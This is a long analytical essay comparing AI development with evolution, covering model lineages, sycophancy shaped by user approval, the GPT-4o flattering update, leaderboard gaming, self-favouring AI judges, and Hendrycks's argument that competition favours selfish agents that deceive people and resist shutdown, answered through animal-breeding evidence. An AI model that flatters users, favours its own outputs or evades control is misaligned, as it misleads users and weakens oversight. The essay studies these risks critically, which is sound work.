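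Spiro also objects that removing a random part from an airliner, or any other modular system, might produce the same pattern. Ordinary software provides a partial test. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly deleted, copied and swapped pieces of code in 22 programs. On average, programs still passed all their tests after 36.8 per cent of these edits. For example, a program that sorts a list by sorting each half works just as well if it sorts the halves in the opposite order. Most of the other edits did damage. Schulte and colleagues suspect that decades of revision and market competition made software robust, much as evolution made organisms robust. But they found similar robustness in programs written for the experiment, which had no such history. The fact that a system tolerates some changes and is damaged by many others is therefore weak evidence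 of an evolutionary past.

Spiro replies that AI matches biology in other ways that modularity would not predict. The appearance of new designs followed an S-shaped curve, and separate groups invented each of 14 features, such as attention (which lets a network focus on relevant parts of its input), three to five times. But many things that grow and then slow down fit an S-shaped curve. Spiro concedes that researchers, unlike separate animal lineages, read each other's papers, so some of these inventions may not have been independent.

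### Family trees of published models

Ablations start from a finished model. To see how designs change from one generation to the next, we need to know which model came from which. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces this for models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to use and adapt. It uses records of 1.86 million models, many of which have a tag naming the model they were made from. Linking models to their parents produces family trees. For example, the tree that starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 members over five generations. The base model had 18 children, only two of which had children of their own.

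Laufer and colleagues then measured how similar related models are by comparing the descriptive labels attached to them, which list details such as licence, languages and task. They didn't compare the models' parameters or behaviour. Their main measure counts the terms in each label and gives more weight to rare ones, so two labels score close to 1 if they share most of their distinctive terms and 0 if they share none. For this analysis, they used only fine-tuned models, which developers make by training an existing model further. They left out models merged from several others so that no model in a tree has more than one parent. They also left out other kinds of derivative, which are far less likely to have descendants.

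Members of the same family were much more alike than random pairs of models, as we would expect if models inherit traits. Surprisingly, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Ordinary mutation should produce the opposite. Suppose a parent has ten traits, and three of them change at random in each child. Each child then shares seven traits with the parent, but two siblings share only about five, because different traits have usually changed in each. If the same three traits instead change in the same way in every child, each still shares seven with the parent, but the siblings share all ten. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if changes are common and tend to go in the same direction.

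Changes in individual traits confirm this. The licence changed in 15 per cent of about 320,000 parent–child pairs, and the task in 23 per cent of pairs. To test whether the licence changes had a direction, Laufer and colleagues ranked the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible ran from top to bottom. Their ranking accounted for 84 per cent of the changes, whereas the best ranking would account for only about half if changes were random. Licences tended to change from restrictive, such as those Google and Meta wrote for their Gemma and Llama models, to permissive, sometimes apparently in breach of the original terms. Models also went from supporting many languages to supporting few, usually including English, and their documentation became about half as long with each generation.

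These drifts belong to the transmission term of the Price equation because they are average differences between parents and children. At least for licences, the trend could occur even if permissively licensed models left no more descendants than others. This supports the more moderate form of the objection from design, which is that selection among models may explain only part of how they change.

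However, changes can follow a consistent direction without being helpful. Mutations in *E. coli* also favour some changes over others, and a strong enough bias of that kind would make bacterial siblings alike without any foresight. On Hugging Face, some of the consistency probably comes from software. About 30 per cent of the documents that accompany derived models contain a phrase indicating that a program generated them, and a tool that fills in the same defaults for every user will make sibling models look similar whatever their developers intended. The family trees are good evidence that labels change fast and in regular directions, but weaker evidence that designers foresaw what would help.

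It is unclear whether the models themselves follow the same pattern. *LLM DNA* (2025) describes trees built from how models behave rather than how people label them. The trees generally recover the known order of descent, such as Llama 2 before Llama 3, without using release dates. They also suggest that Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families have changed faster than Llama. So models inherit behaviour, but we can't tell from this whether siblings behave more like each other than like their parent.

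Some models have several parents. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) describes an Nvidia model descended from both a Google image model and an Alibaba language model. Laufer and colleagues liken such mergers to sexual reproduction, but recombining models does not by itself amount to sexual selection.

### Tools that make new ideas fit

New ideas in deep learning, the branch of AI that uses large neural networks, do not look like random changes. The obvious explanation is that researchers use their expertise to choose them. Kaznatcheev and Kording propose another, based on facilitated variation in biology, where other parts of the body adjust when one part changes, as when blood vessels grow to supply an enlarged muscle. They treat the process that turns a written idea into a trained model as the model's development. If the rest of the system adjusts when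 one part changes, a new idea is more likely to work, however its author came up with it.

| What has to fit together | What people once did | What now does it |
|---|---|---|
| The network's parameters and its task | Wrote detailed rules by hand | Training, which adjusts the parameters to reduce errors |
| Settings such as network size and speed of learning | Tried values one by one | Programs that search for good settings |
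| The measure of error and the formulas for reducing it | Worked out the formulas with calculus | Automatic differentiation, which derives them from the code |

Kording's experience illustrates the last row. In 2002 he had to write code to calculate a network's error and separate code to calculate how the error would change with each parameter. If he changed one and made a mistake in the other, the model usually failed. Twenty years later, Kaznatcheev had to write only the first piece, because software produced the second. A researcher can now try an unusual measure of error without changing other code to match.

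This qualifies the objection from design, because some of what looks like researchers' foresight may result from their tools. Suppose two researchers have the same good idea, which works with only one in 20 possible settings. The one who tries a single setting will usually conclude that the idea is bad, while the one with a program that tries all 20 will discover that it is good.

Zhao and colleagues kept the training settings fixed instead of adjusting them for each Transformer change. Some of the changes that failed might have succeeded with settings of their own, so the low success rates may understate how many changes can work. But Zhao and colleagues also report that when Narang's team tried 25 configurations of one disappointing variant, 23 still underperformed.

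Kaznatcheev and Kording acknowledge that their account is not quantitative. They do not estimate how much of the field's success comes from adaptable tools and how much from good judgment. One could compare how often new ideas worked before and after a tool such as automatic differentiation became common, although failed ideas from the earlier period would be hard to find. Automatic differentiation has an effect on later ideas like that of facilitated variation in biology. But people designed it to save themselves work, whereas past selection made animal development flexible without anyone planning it.

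### Is machine change slow and gradual?

Evolution by natural selection is slow largely because useful mutations must first arise and then spread over generations of reproduction. AI developers face neither delay. Zhao and colleagues needed about 16 hours on eight chips to train each of their smaller models, and a developer can modify a published model without waiting for anyone else. Even researchers who predict no better than chance which ideas will work can make rapid progress if they can test many ideas and copy the successful ones.

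The record is mixed on whether AI designs improve gradually. Many of the changes that helped in Narang and colleagues' tests were minor. Two of them, a new way of keeping signals within a manageable range and a new formula for processing them, are part of the standard design that Zhao and colleagues used as their starting point five years later. Darwin expected improvements to accumulate in this way. But in Zhao and colleagues' tests, changes that departed further from the usual way of calculating attention were neither more nor less likely to help, and the more radical changes included both the best performer and the worst.

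Spiro sees bursts instead of steady accumulation, with 16 new designs in 2017, the year of the Transformer, and 19 in 2021. But the yearly counts varied less, relative to their average, than in either of the fossil records Spiro uses for comparison, those of early trilobites and of the mammals that spread after the dinosaurs died out. The counts also don't measure how much each design differed from its predecessors.

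Making a model bigger is the clearest example of a large step that works. When Zhao and colleagues increased a model from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters without changing the basic design or the amount of training text, the average score rose by 1.6 points. None of the 19 changes to the smaller model raised it as much. Developers have good reason to expect such a gain before they pay for it. They can therefore more than double a model's size in one generation, whereas a mutation that did the same to an animal would probably kill it.

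The inference that machines will change slowly and gradually therefore fails, because it assumes blind variation and generations that take time. Nor does it follow that machines will change mainly in leaps. Developers can safely take large steps where they can predict the result, as with a model's size. But they can't predict the results of most changes to a model's internal design, so they still try many variants and keep the few that work, and progress may be gradual even when it is fast.

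## Human and machine approval as a counterpart to mate choice

Developers who try many variants of a chatbot and keep the few that work often judge them by asking people which of two answers they like better. But people can like an answer that does them no good, so models might acquire traits merely because they please people, much as peacocks acquired their tails through mate choice.

### How approval shapes models

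OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. It starts with a base model that has learned to predict text and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them.

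Asking people about every answer would take too long, so developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The standard formula gives each answer a reward r:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose people pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55 per cent of the time. The flattering answer then has a reward 0.2 higher than the other. Developers usually penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. If this penalty has weight β, the best balance between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(0.2/β). With β at 0.1, a model that began by flattering people half the time will end up doing so 88 per cent of the time, so a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. The habit stops growing at that point because more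 flattery would increase the penalty by more than the reward. Similarly, a constant preference for long tails in birds makes tails longer only until the loss in survival outweighs the gain in mating.

Answers compete with each other in training, and whole models compete for approval on public comparison sites, of which Chatbot Arena is the best known. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into scores with a rescaled version of the same formula, so a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 per cent of their contests. The site can rank two models that have never been compared directly, because the formula assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A would usually beat C. People's preferences may not follow this rule, just as the yeast that Lenski describes did not.

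### A flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. If so, flattery increased because the restraint on it weakened, and people's preferences need not have changed. Similarly, birds with a constant preference for long tails would evolve longer ones if their predators disappeared. But OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no test that separates the effects of the changes.

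The checks before release failed too. OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of those used to approve a release measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval. Two days after the release, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

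### Private contests on a leaderboard

A public ranking gives developers another reason to seek approval. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million contests on Chatbot Arena and found that the site let some companies enter many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

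Publishing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are identical. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice, and it scored 1,069 under one name and 1,052 under the other, with four competitors in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. If chance gives scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical entries will on average score about 20 points too high. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Voters may really have preferred the first, although the margins of error overlap slightly.

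Luck of this kind distorts the ranking but doesn't shape later models, because a successor cannot inherit a lucky score. Private testing changes what models are like only if the tested versions really differ and later models keep the differences that won. This may well happen when a company tests versions with different conversational manners. After Llama 4 came out, the organisers of Chatbot Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised its entry to suit human preferences.

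Companies can also train on the site's data. Singh and colleagues trained several copies of a model on data mixtures of the same size but with different shares of Arena data. When that share rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a test that resembles the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little on other tasks. Doing better on the Arena's questions is useful in itself because they come from real people, but a gain that does not extend to other tasks is a narrower achievement than a high rank suggests. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

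### How much people like flattery, and what it does to them

Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on questions about personal conduct and found that they endorsed what users had done about 50 per cent more often than people did. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The study used only forum cases in which the verdict was that they were, and the models sided with the user in 51 per cent of these. In one case that The Decoder recounts, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called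 it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some used a chatbot about as sycophantic as commercial models, and the rest used one set not to be sycophantic. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. The version of the study in *Science* has similar results from three experiments with 2,405 people in all. The researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The study also didn't compare either chatbot with using no chatbot.

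In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did include people without a chatbot. Their 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 settings, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Each participant first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI model. The model was sycophantic, since it was 29 percentage points more likely to bring up an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent had expected the model to drive people apart. Apparently the model's answers contained enough useful information to outweigh its bias. In tasks with a correct answer, it made people slightly more accurate.

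A third group used a version instructed to be more sycophantic. Its bias towards supporting arguments was twice as large, and it drew people together less. People found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. The evidence that they were less willing to use it again was weaker.

This result can be reconciled with that of Cheng and colleagues, whose participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot, because the two experiments tested different ranges of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues compared a typical amount with very little, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical amount with a great deal. Both results make sense if people like some agreement but not too much. The difference in subject may also matter, because people probably want more sympathy after a quarrel than when choosing investments. If people like a certain level of sycophancy best and current models are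 near it, approval will keep sycophancy roughly where it is. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time.

The preference for agreement also depends on who is choosing. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) analysed three datasets of human choices between answers, of the kind developers use to train models. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The last column below covers only invalid claims about morals or personal relationships. It gives the percentage of cases in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

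| Collection | Who chose | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 |

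Overall, people only slightly preferred agreement, and agreeing was often appropriate because the user was right. But visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly preferred answers that supported bad moral claims, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred answers that did not. The collections also differ in their questions and instructions, so differences between the two groups may not explain the whole gap. A developer can probably still reduce the pressure towards flattery by changing whom it asks and how.

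### Users and peahens

| Feature | Mate choice | Approval of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| What the choice controls | Which animals have offspring | Which answers training reinforces, which versions developers release and which models people use |
| Biases that a trait can exploit | Some preferences are older than the trait | People enjoyed agreement long before chatbots existed |
| Who bears the cost | Mostly the animal with the trait | Mostly the user |
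| What limits the trait | Lower survival | Other reward signals, complaints and competition |
| What happens to the taste as the trait spreads | It can spread too, since offspring inherit both | Nothing, through inheritance |

Mate choice and human approval are most alike when a trait succeeds by exploiting an existing bias. Male platyfish lack the long, sword-like tail of their relatives, the swordtails. But when Alexandra Basolo fitted some of them with artificial swords, in an experiment she published in 1990, female platyfish preferred those males. The preference may therefore have existed before any fish had a sword, and the first male to grow one could have benefited from it. In much the same way, chatbots can win approval by telling people they are right, because people already like to hear it.

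The analogy holds less well for the disadvantages of an attractive trait. A long tail endangers a peacock, which limits how long tails can get and, according to the handicap principle, makes them an honest sign of health. A bad model can flatter as easily as a good one, so users can't judge a model's quality by its flattery. Flattery also doesn't endanger the model unless people notice and object, as they did with GPT-4o.

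A peahen's choice affects only her own offspring, whereas developers pool the choices of many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and that no single default personality could suit them all. Models can also adapt to a particular person without any selection, which a peacock cannot do for an individual peahen. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, 14 models agreed inappropriately more often, by an average of about 7 percentage points.

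Runaway selection requires the taste to grow along with the trait. A person's taste for flattery is not inherited together with the model's flattery, so something else would have to link them, as with the pigeon fancier. Habit is the obvious candidate, since people who grow used to flattery might come to want more of it.

Some evidence supports this. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment that followed users over time and found the effect in its title. Giving people a choice of neutral, challenging and sycophantic systems did not reduce their preference for sycophancy. If human company becomes less satisfying, people may turn to the chatbot more, and their ratings will then count for more in its training. But people can enjoy human company less without wanting a more flattering chatbot, and Conlon and Schwardmann's results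 suggest that most people do not want one. For human users, the evidence fits a fairly stable taste better than a runaway process.

### When the judge and the judged are related

Developers also use AI models to grade other models' answers, because this is quicker and cheaper than asking people. These judges can pass a preference on to the models trained on their grades. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make a judge favour agreement, and turned them into grading instructions. They then trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps under each set of instructions, and again under instructions that played down the same quality. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the instructions stressed the quality. Randomly chosen qualities raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. The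 effect is modest, given that the researchers had selected qualities likely to produce it. The judge's standard also came from fixed written instructions, so it was no more like a peahen's preference than a pigeon fancier's standard is.

The resemblance to mate choice is closer when a judge favours its own kind. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng asked language models to evaluate summaries of news articles. The models tended to favour their own summaries, and did so more strongly when the researchers had trained them to recognise their own writing. Koki Wataoka and colleagues offered a simpler explanation the same year. They found that judges overrate text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it, and a model's own text is usually easy for it to predict. Dawei Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that judges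 also favoured models that had learned from the judge's output or belonged to the same model family.

A model's preference for its own work is not a bias if that work is better. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 using mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions with verifiable answers. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified, because those answers were more often correct. But when a strong model was wrong, it was especially likely to favour its own answer.

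Open-ended work has no answer key, so the research group Epoch AI judges models by the criteria a human employee would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes testing models this way on tasks from the group's own work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met this standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Models can also misjudge their own work. In a pilot experiment that Hong and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, and 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This mistake is a reason to doubt such a model as a judge, though it doesn't show that the model prefers its own work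 to someone else's.

Pleasing an AI judge can also mean serving the user less well. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi had the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user intended. This is one user's opinion and not a measurement.

If a company's current model grades the answers that train its successor, and the successor then becomes the judge, the new model could inherit both a style of answering and a preference for that style. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model they had made to prefer owls passed this preference to another model through lists of numbers alone, provided the two shared a base model. A preference and the trait it favours could therefore pass together down a lineage of models, as they do in Fisher's birds.

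The evidence of self-preference doesn't establish runaway selection. A judge that prefers answers like its own will keep a lineage from changing much, whereas runaway selection requires a judge that prefers answers more extreme than its own. For example, a model might write 1,000-word answers but, as a judge, prefer answers 10 per cent longer. If it remains the judge for every generation, its successors' answers will settle at 1,100 words. If each successor takes over as judge and also prefers answers 10 per cent longer than its own, answers will reach 1,210 words in the second generation and about 2,600 in the tenth.

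A 2024 experiment comes close to this arrangement. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had a model grade its own answers, trained it on the results, and repeated the process with the new version as writer and judge. The average answer more than doubled in length between the first version and the third. A runaway process would produce similar growth, but longer answers can be better, and the versions' grades also came to agree more with people's. The researchers did not measure whether the preference for length grew stronger with each version, so a constant preference for long answers could explain the growth equally well.

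Researchers could test for runaway selection by training ten generations of models from the same starting point in three ways. One set of lineages would keep its original judge. Another would replace the judge in each generation with the newest model of the lineage. The third would replace the judge just as often, but with models from an unrelated family, to check whether newer judges simply prefer different answers. In each generation, the experimenters would measure a trait such as length or flattery, show the judges pairs of answers that differ only in that trait, and ask people which answers helped them more. If selection is runaway, the trait and the judges' preference for it should rise together when judges come from the same lineage, and keep rising after people stop finding the answers more helpful. If the trait levels off as early as it does with a constant judge, the runaway hypothesis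 is wrong, at least for that trait. AI companies could look for the same pattern in their own records of which models graded which.

### Is this just artificial selection?

A rival view is that selective breeding explains all of this without a comparison to mate choice, because people decide which models to copy. On this view, users are like pigeon breeders who favor odd traits, and OpenAI returned to its previous model as a breeder returns to earlier stock after a bad result. Breeding can also produce animals whose appealing traits make them suffer, so a harmful ornament isn't evidence of anything like sexual selection.

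Selection by user approval is artificial selection by definition, and that explains the GPT-4o episode more simply than a comparison with peahens does. Artificial selection does not require anyone to intend to change the breed. OpenAI did not set out to make a model that flatters people, and someone who clicks a thumbs-up likes one answer and has no plan for the next model. In that respect users do resemble peahens, which choose a mate without planning the future of the species.

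Calling approval mate choice rather than selective breeding changes the predictions only if judges' tastes change with the models. A breeder with a fixed standard pushes a trait up to that standard and no further, and the evidence suggests that human users do roughly the same. If AI judges inherit their standards from the models they grade, breeding is the wrong comparison, because those standards can change as the models do.

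Choosers can therefore still drive harmful traits without sexual selection, but the harm falls elsewhere. Antlers burdened the elk that carried them, whereas a flattering model mainly harms the people who approve of it, so we should expect harm to users before harm to the models' own prospects. The harm also need not last. Within days, OpenAI removed a trait that its users' ratings had favoured, because it could see the damage and had kept the previous version.

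## Breeding, domestication and the dispute over selfish AI

A model that flatters people may harm them without resisting them. Hendrycks expects competition to favour worse AI agents, ones that deceive people, accumulate power and prevent anyone from switching them off. Whether he is right depends less on where new variants of AI come from than on who decides which variants spread and what criteria they use.

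### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues from the premises that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. He supports the second premise by arguing that AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions. Agents will vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. New agents will resemble old ones because developers customise, copy or imitate existing ones. Some will spread faster than others because people adopt the ones that work best.

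Hendrycks links these conditions to selfishness through what he calls side-constraints, the rules an agent must follow while pursuing its task. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught. The two agents behave alike most of the time, but when breaking the law would be profitable, only the second can do it. If companies adopt whichever agents earn the most, the second kind spreads, even if nobody intended that. Hendrycks also expects competition to make companies check their agents less and delegate more to them, until people have little influence over what later generations are like.

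How far lawbreaking spreads among agents depends on the penalties. Suppose agents willing to break the law spread 2 per cent faster in each round of copying. After 100 rounds, the ratio of lawbreaking to law-abiding agents will be about seven times what it was at the start. If regulators or customers also catch and withdraw 3 per cent of the lawbreakers in every round, the ratio will instead fall to about a third of its starting value. Hendrycks's prediction therefore requires competition to weaken the safeguards as well as reward the behaviour.

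Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. In this sense, he writes, an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish. But a perfectly obedient machine could do that, so the much stronger claim that AIs will seek dominance and resist control needs separate evidence.

Selection sometimes favours animals that help their relatives, or that help others who will help them in return. Hendrycks doubts that either kind of helping would protect people from far more capable AIs, since people would not be the AIs' relatives and might have little to offer in return.

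### Selection by people who look ahead

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals, partly because people kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AIs undergo it in the broad sense, which includes breeding, and then predicts the traits we would expect from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection occurs in both cases, but they think the traits it produces depend on which kind it is.

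They call the alternative domestication, which means that people control reproduction. GPT-4 was domesticated because it did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. But domesticated AIs need not be safe. An army could select AIs for how well they kill, just as some breeders select dogs for fighting.

Designers can direct variation, selection or both. Boudry and Friederich consider directing selection more consequential, because intelligent selectors would determine what kind of variant spreads even if every variant arose at random. Dog breeders, for example, have always depended on blind mutation but still produced docile dogs. If they are right, whether AI becomes selfish depends more on how variants are selected than on whether they are engineered or arise at random.

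Control over variation alone would not be enough to prevent selfishness. Suppose developers make each new version of an agent less selfish than the last, but the most selfish versions spread fastest. If design lowers average selfishness by 2 points per generation and selection raises it by 3, then by the Price equation the average rises by 1. If the two figures were reversed, it would fall by 1. Whether control over selection matters more than control over variation therefore depends on the size of each effect, and developers can change a model's behaviour through training far more than a breeder can change a puppy's genes.

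Markets are a harder case for Boudry and Friederich, because many people's purchases may together produce a result that none of them wanted. They reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite commercial competition. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, for example, exposed serious security failures, and the legal costs helped to bankrupt the airline. But passengers bear the risk of flying and hear about crashes, so airlines that want customers have to be safe. This pressure is much weaker if an AI agent harms people who are not its customers, or if nobody can trace the harm to it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI's wide range of uses and its opacity make it harder to regulate than a reactor, but they see no reason why either would favour selfishness.

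### Foxes bred for tameness

The best-known experiment on breeding for docility began in the Soviet Union in 1959. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms, and bred those that reacted least fearfully when someone put a hand into their cage. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that only about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females in each generation became parents. Within about ten generations, some foxes sought out human company. In the popular version of the story, Belyaev turned wild animals into something like dogs, and floppy ears, curled tails and white patches appeared as by-products of selection for tameness.

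Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) show in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* that much of this is wrong. Belyaev's foxes descended from animals that fur farmers on Prince Edward Island, Canada, had bred in captivity since the late nineteenth century. Those farmed foxes were already unusually friendly, and some had white patches or floppy ears. White patches did become more common in Belyaev's tame line, at 12 per cent compared with 1 per cent among unselected foxes. But ears that stayed floppy past three weeks of age were very rare in both groups, at 0.23 and 0.17 per cent. Both populations were also small enough for chance to produce large differences between them.

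Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from the start, disputes this account. According to Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, she accepts that some farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive, but puts their share below 10 per cent. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but objects that Lord and colleagues define domestication traits so strictly that they exclude features most domesticated animals share.

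Boudry and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks requires only that breeding docile animals leads to docile descendants, which neither side disputes, so it does not depend on the ears. The criticism matters more for how quickly this can happen. Belyaev was making an existing temperament more common, so he did not have to wait for new mutations. When he tried the same thing with wild river otters that were not used to people, so few of them bred in captivity that the experiment ended. Selection for docility works quickly only if some of the candidates are fairly docile to begin with. AI developers have an advantage because they can train a model to be docile instead of hoping to find one that is.

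The fox experiment also suggests that selecting for outward behaviour can change an animal's internal state. Belyaev judged the foxes by their reactions to people, but Lord and colleagues note that the unselected foxes also had higher levels of stress hormones. The tame foxes therefore seem to have been calmer, not just better at hiding their fear. This may not carry over to AI models, which, unlike foxes, might be able to recognise the purpose of a test.

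### Hens bred for eggs

Belyaev selected for the trait he wanted. Egg producers want hens that lay well and live together peacefully, but for a long time they selected only for laying. Hens that share a cage peck at each other and sometimes kill and eat their cage-mates, so farmers often trim their beaks.

The geneticist Bruce Griffing worked out in the 1960s how selection for output could make this worse. In his theory, a hen's genes affect the output of a cage in two ways:

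contribution to the cage = D + (n − 1) × A

- **D**, the direct effect, is what her genes add to her own output.
- **A**, the associative effect, is what they add to the output of each cage-mate. It is negative if she harms them.
- **n** is the number of hens in the cage.

A hen in a cage of 12 might have genes that add 20 eggs a year to her own output but reduce each cage-mate's output by 5. Her net effect on the cage's output is 20 − 11 × 5 = −35 eggs a year. A breeder would keep her when counting only her own eggs, but not when counting the whole cage's. If genes that increase a hen's own laying also tend to make her harm others, selecting the best individual layers will make hens more aggressive.

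William Muir of Purdue University began testing the alternative in 1982. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996), he describes housing the daughters of each cockerel together and keeping or rejecting each family as a group. Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, add that egg production rose from 91 to 237 eggs for each hen originally placed in a cage. Part of that increase occurred because more hens survived to lay.

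These figures come from different generations, so something other than breeding may have changed between them. A better test compared the group-selected hens side by side with unselected hens from the same original stock, and with hens from the commercial line that had supplied that stock. Breeders had meanwhile continued to select the commercial line for productivity. None of the hens had trimmed beaks.

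| Line | What breeders selected | Egg production in single cages | Egg production in cages of 12 | Deaths by 58 weeks of age in cages of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Productive hens, tested alone | Highest | Below the group-selected line | 89% |
| Unselected | Nothing | Lowest | Below the group-selected line | 54% |
| Group-selected | Productive family cages | Middle | Highest | 20% |

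Selecting the best individual layers and selecting the best cages therefore had opposite effects on how hens treated each other. Because there was only one line of each kind, chance or some other feature of the commercial programme could explain part of the difference. But *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes similar results in other organisms, such as *Arabidopsis*, whose leaf area responded to selection among groups but not among individuals.

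*Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* gives the usual explanation, that the most productive hens in a coop are the bullies, so breeding from them produces more bullies. That does not fit the commercial line, whose breeders tested each hen in her own cage, where she could not lay more eggs by pecking others. Either the genes that made these hens productive also made them aggressive, or aggression increased for some other reason and the test could not detect it. In both cases, the breeders got a trait they had not selected for and did not want.

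Muir and colleagues also describe an experiment with Japanese quail which shows that breeders can avoid this without selecting whole groups. The researchers kept quail in cages of 16 and selected individual birds for their weight at 43 days. In one line the cage-mates were half-siblings, and in the other they were a random mix. Only the line housed with relatives became significantly heavier, and fewer of its birds died from fighting and cannibalism (6.6 per cent compared with 8.5). A quail that pecks its siblings harms birds that share its genes, so families of aggressive birds do badly even when breeders select only on individual weight.

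Both experiments support Boudry and Friederich's view that directing selection can matter more than directing variation. The quail lines differed only in which birds lived together, and Muir's hens became less aggressive although their mutations were undirected. But the hens also count against the claim in *The Selfish Machine* that in domestication "everything depends on the desires of the breeders". Breeders did not want cannibalistic hens, but the outcome depended on what they measured, much as rewarding users' approval made a chatbot flatter them.

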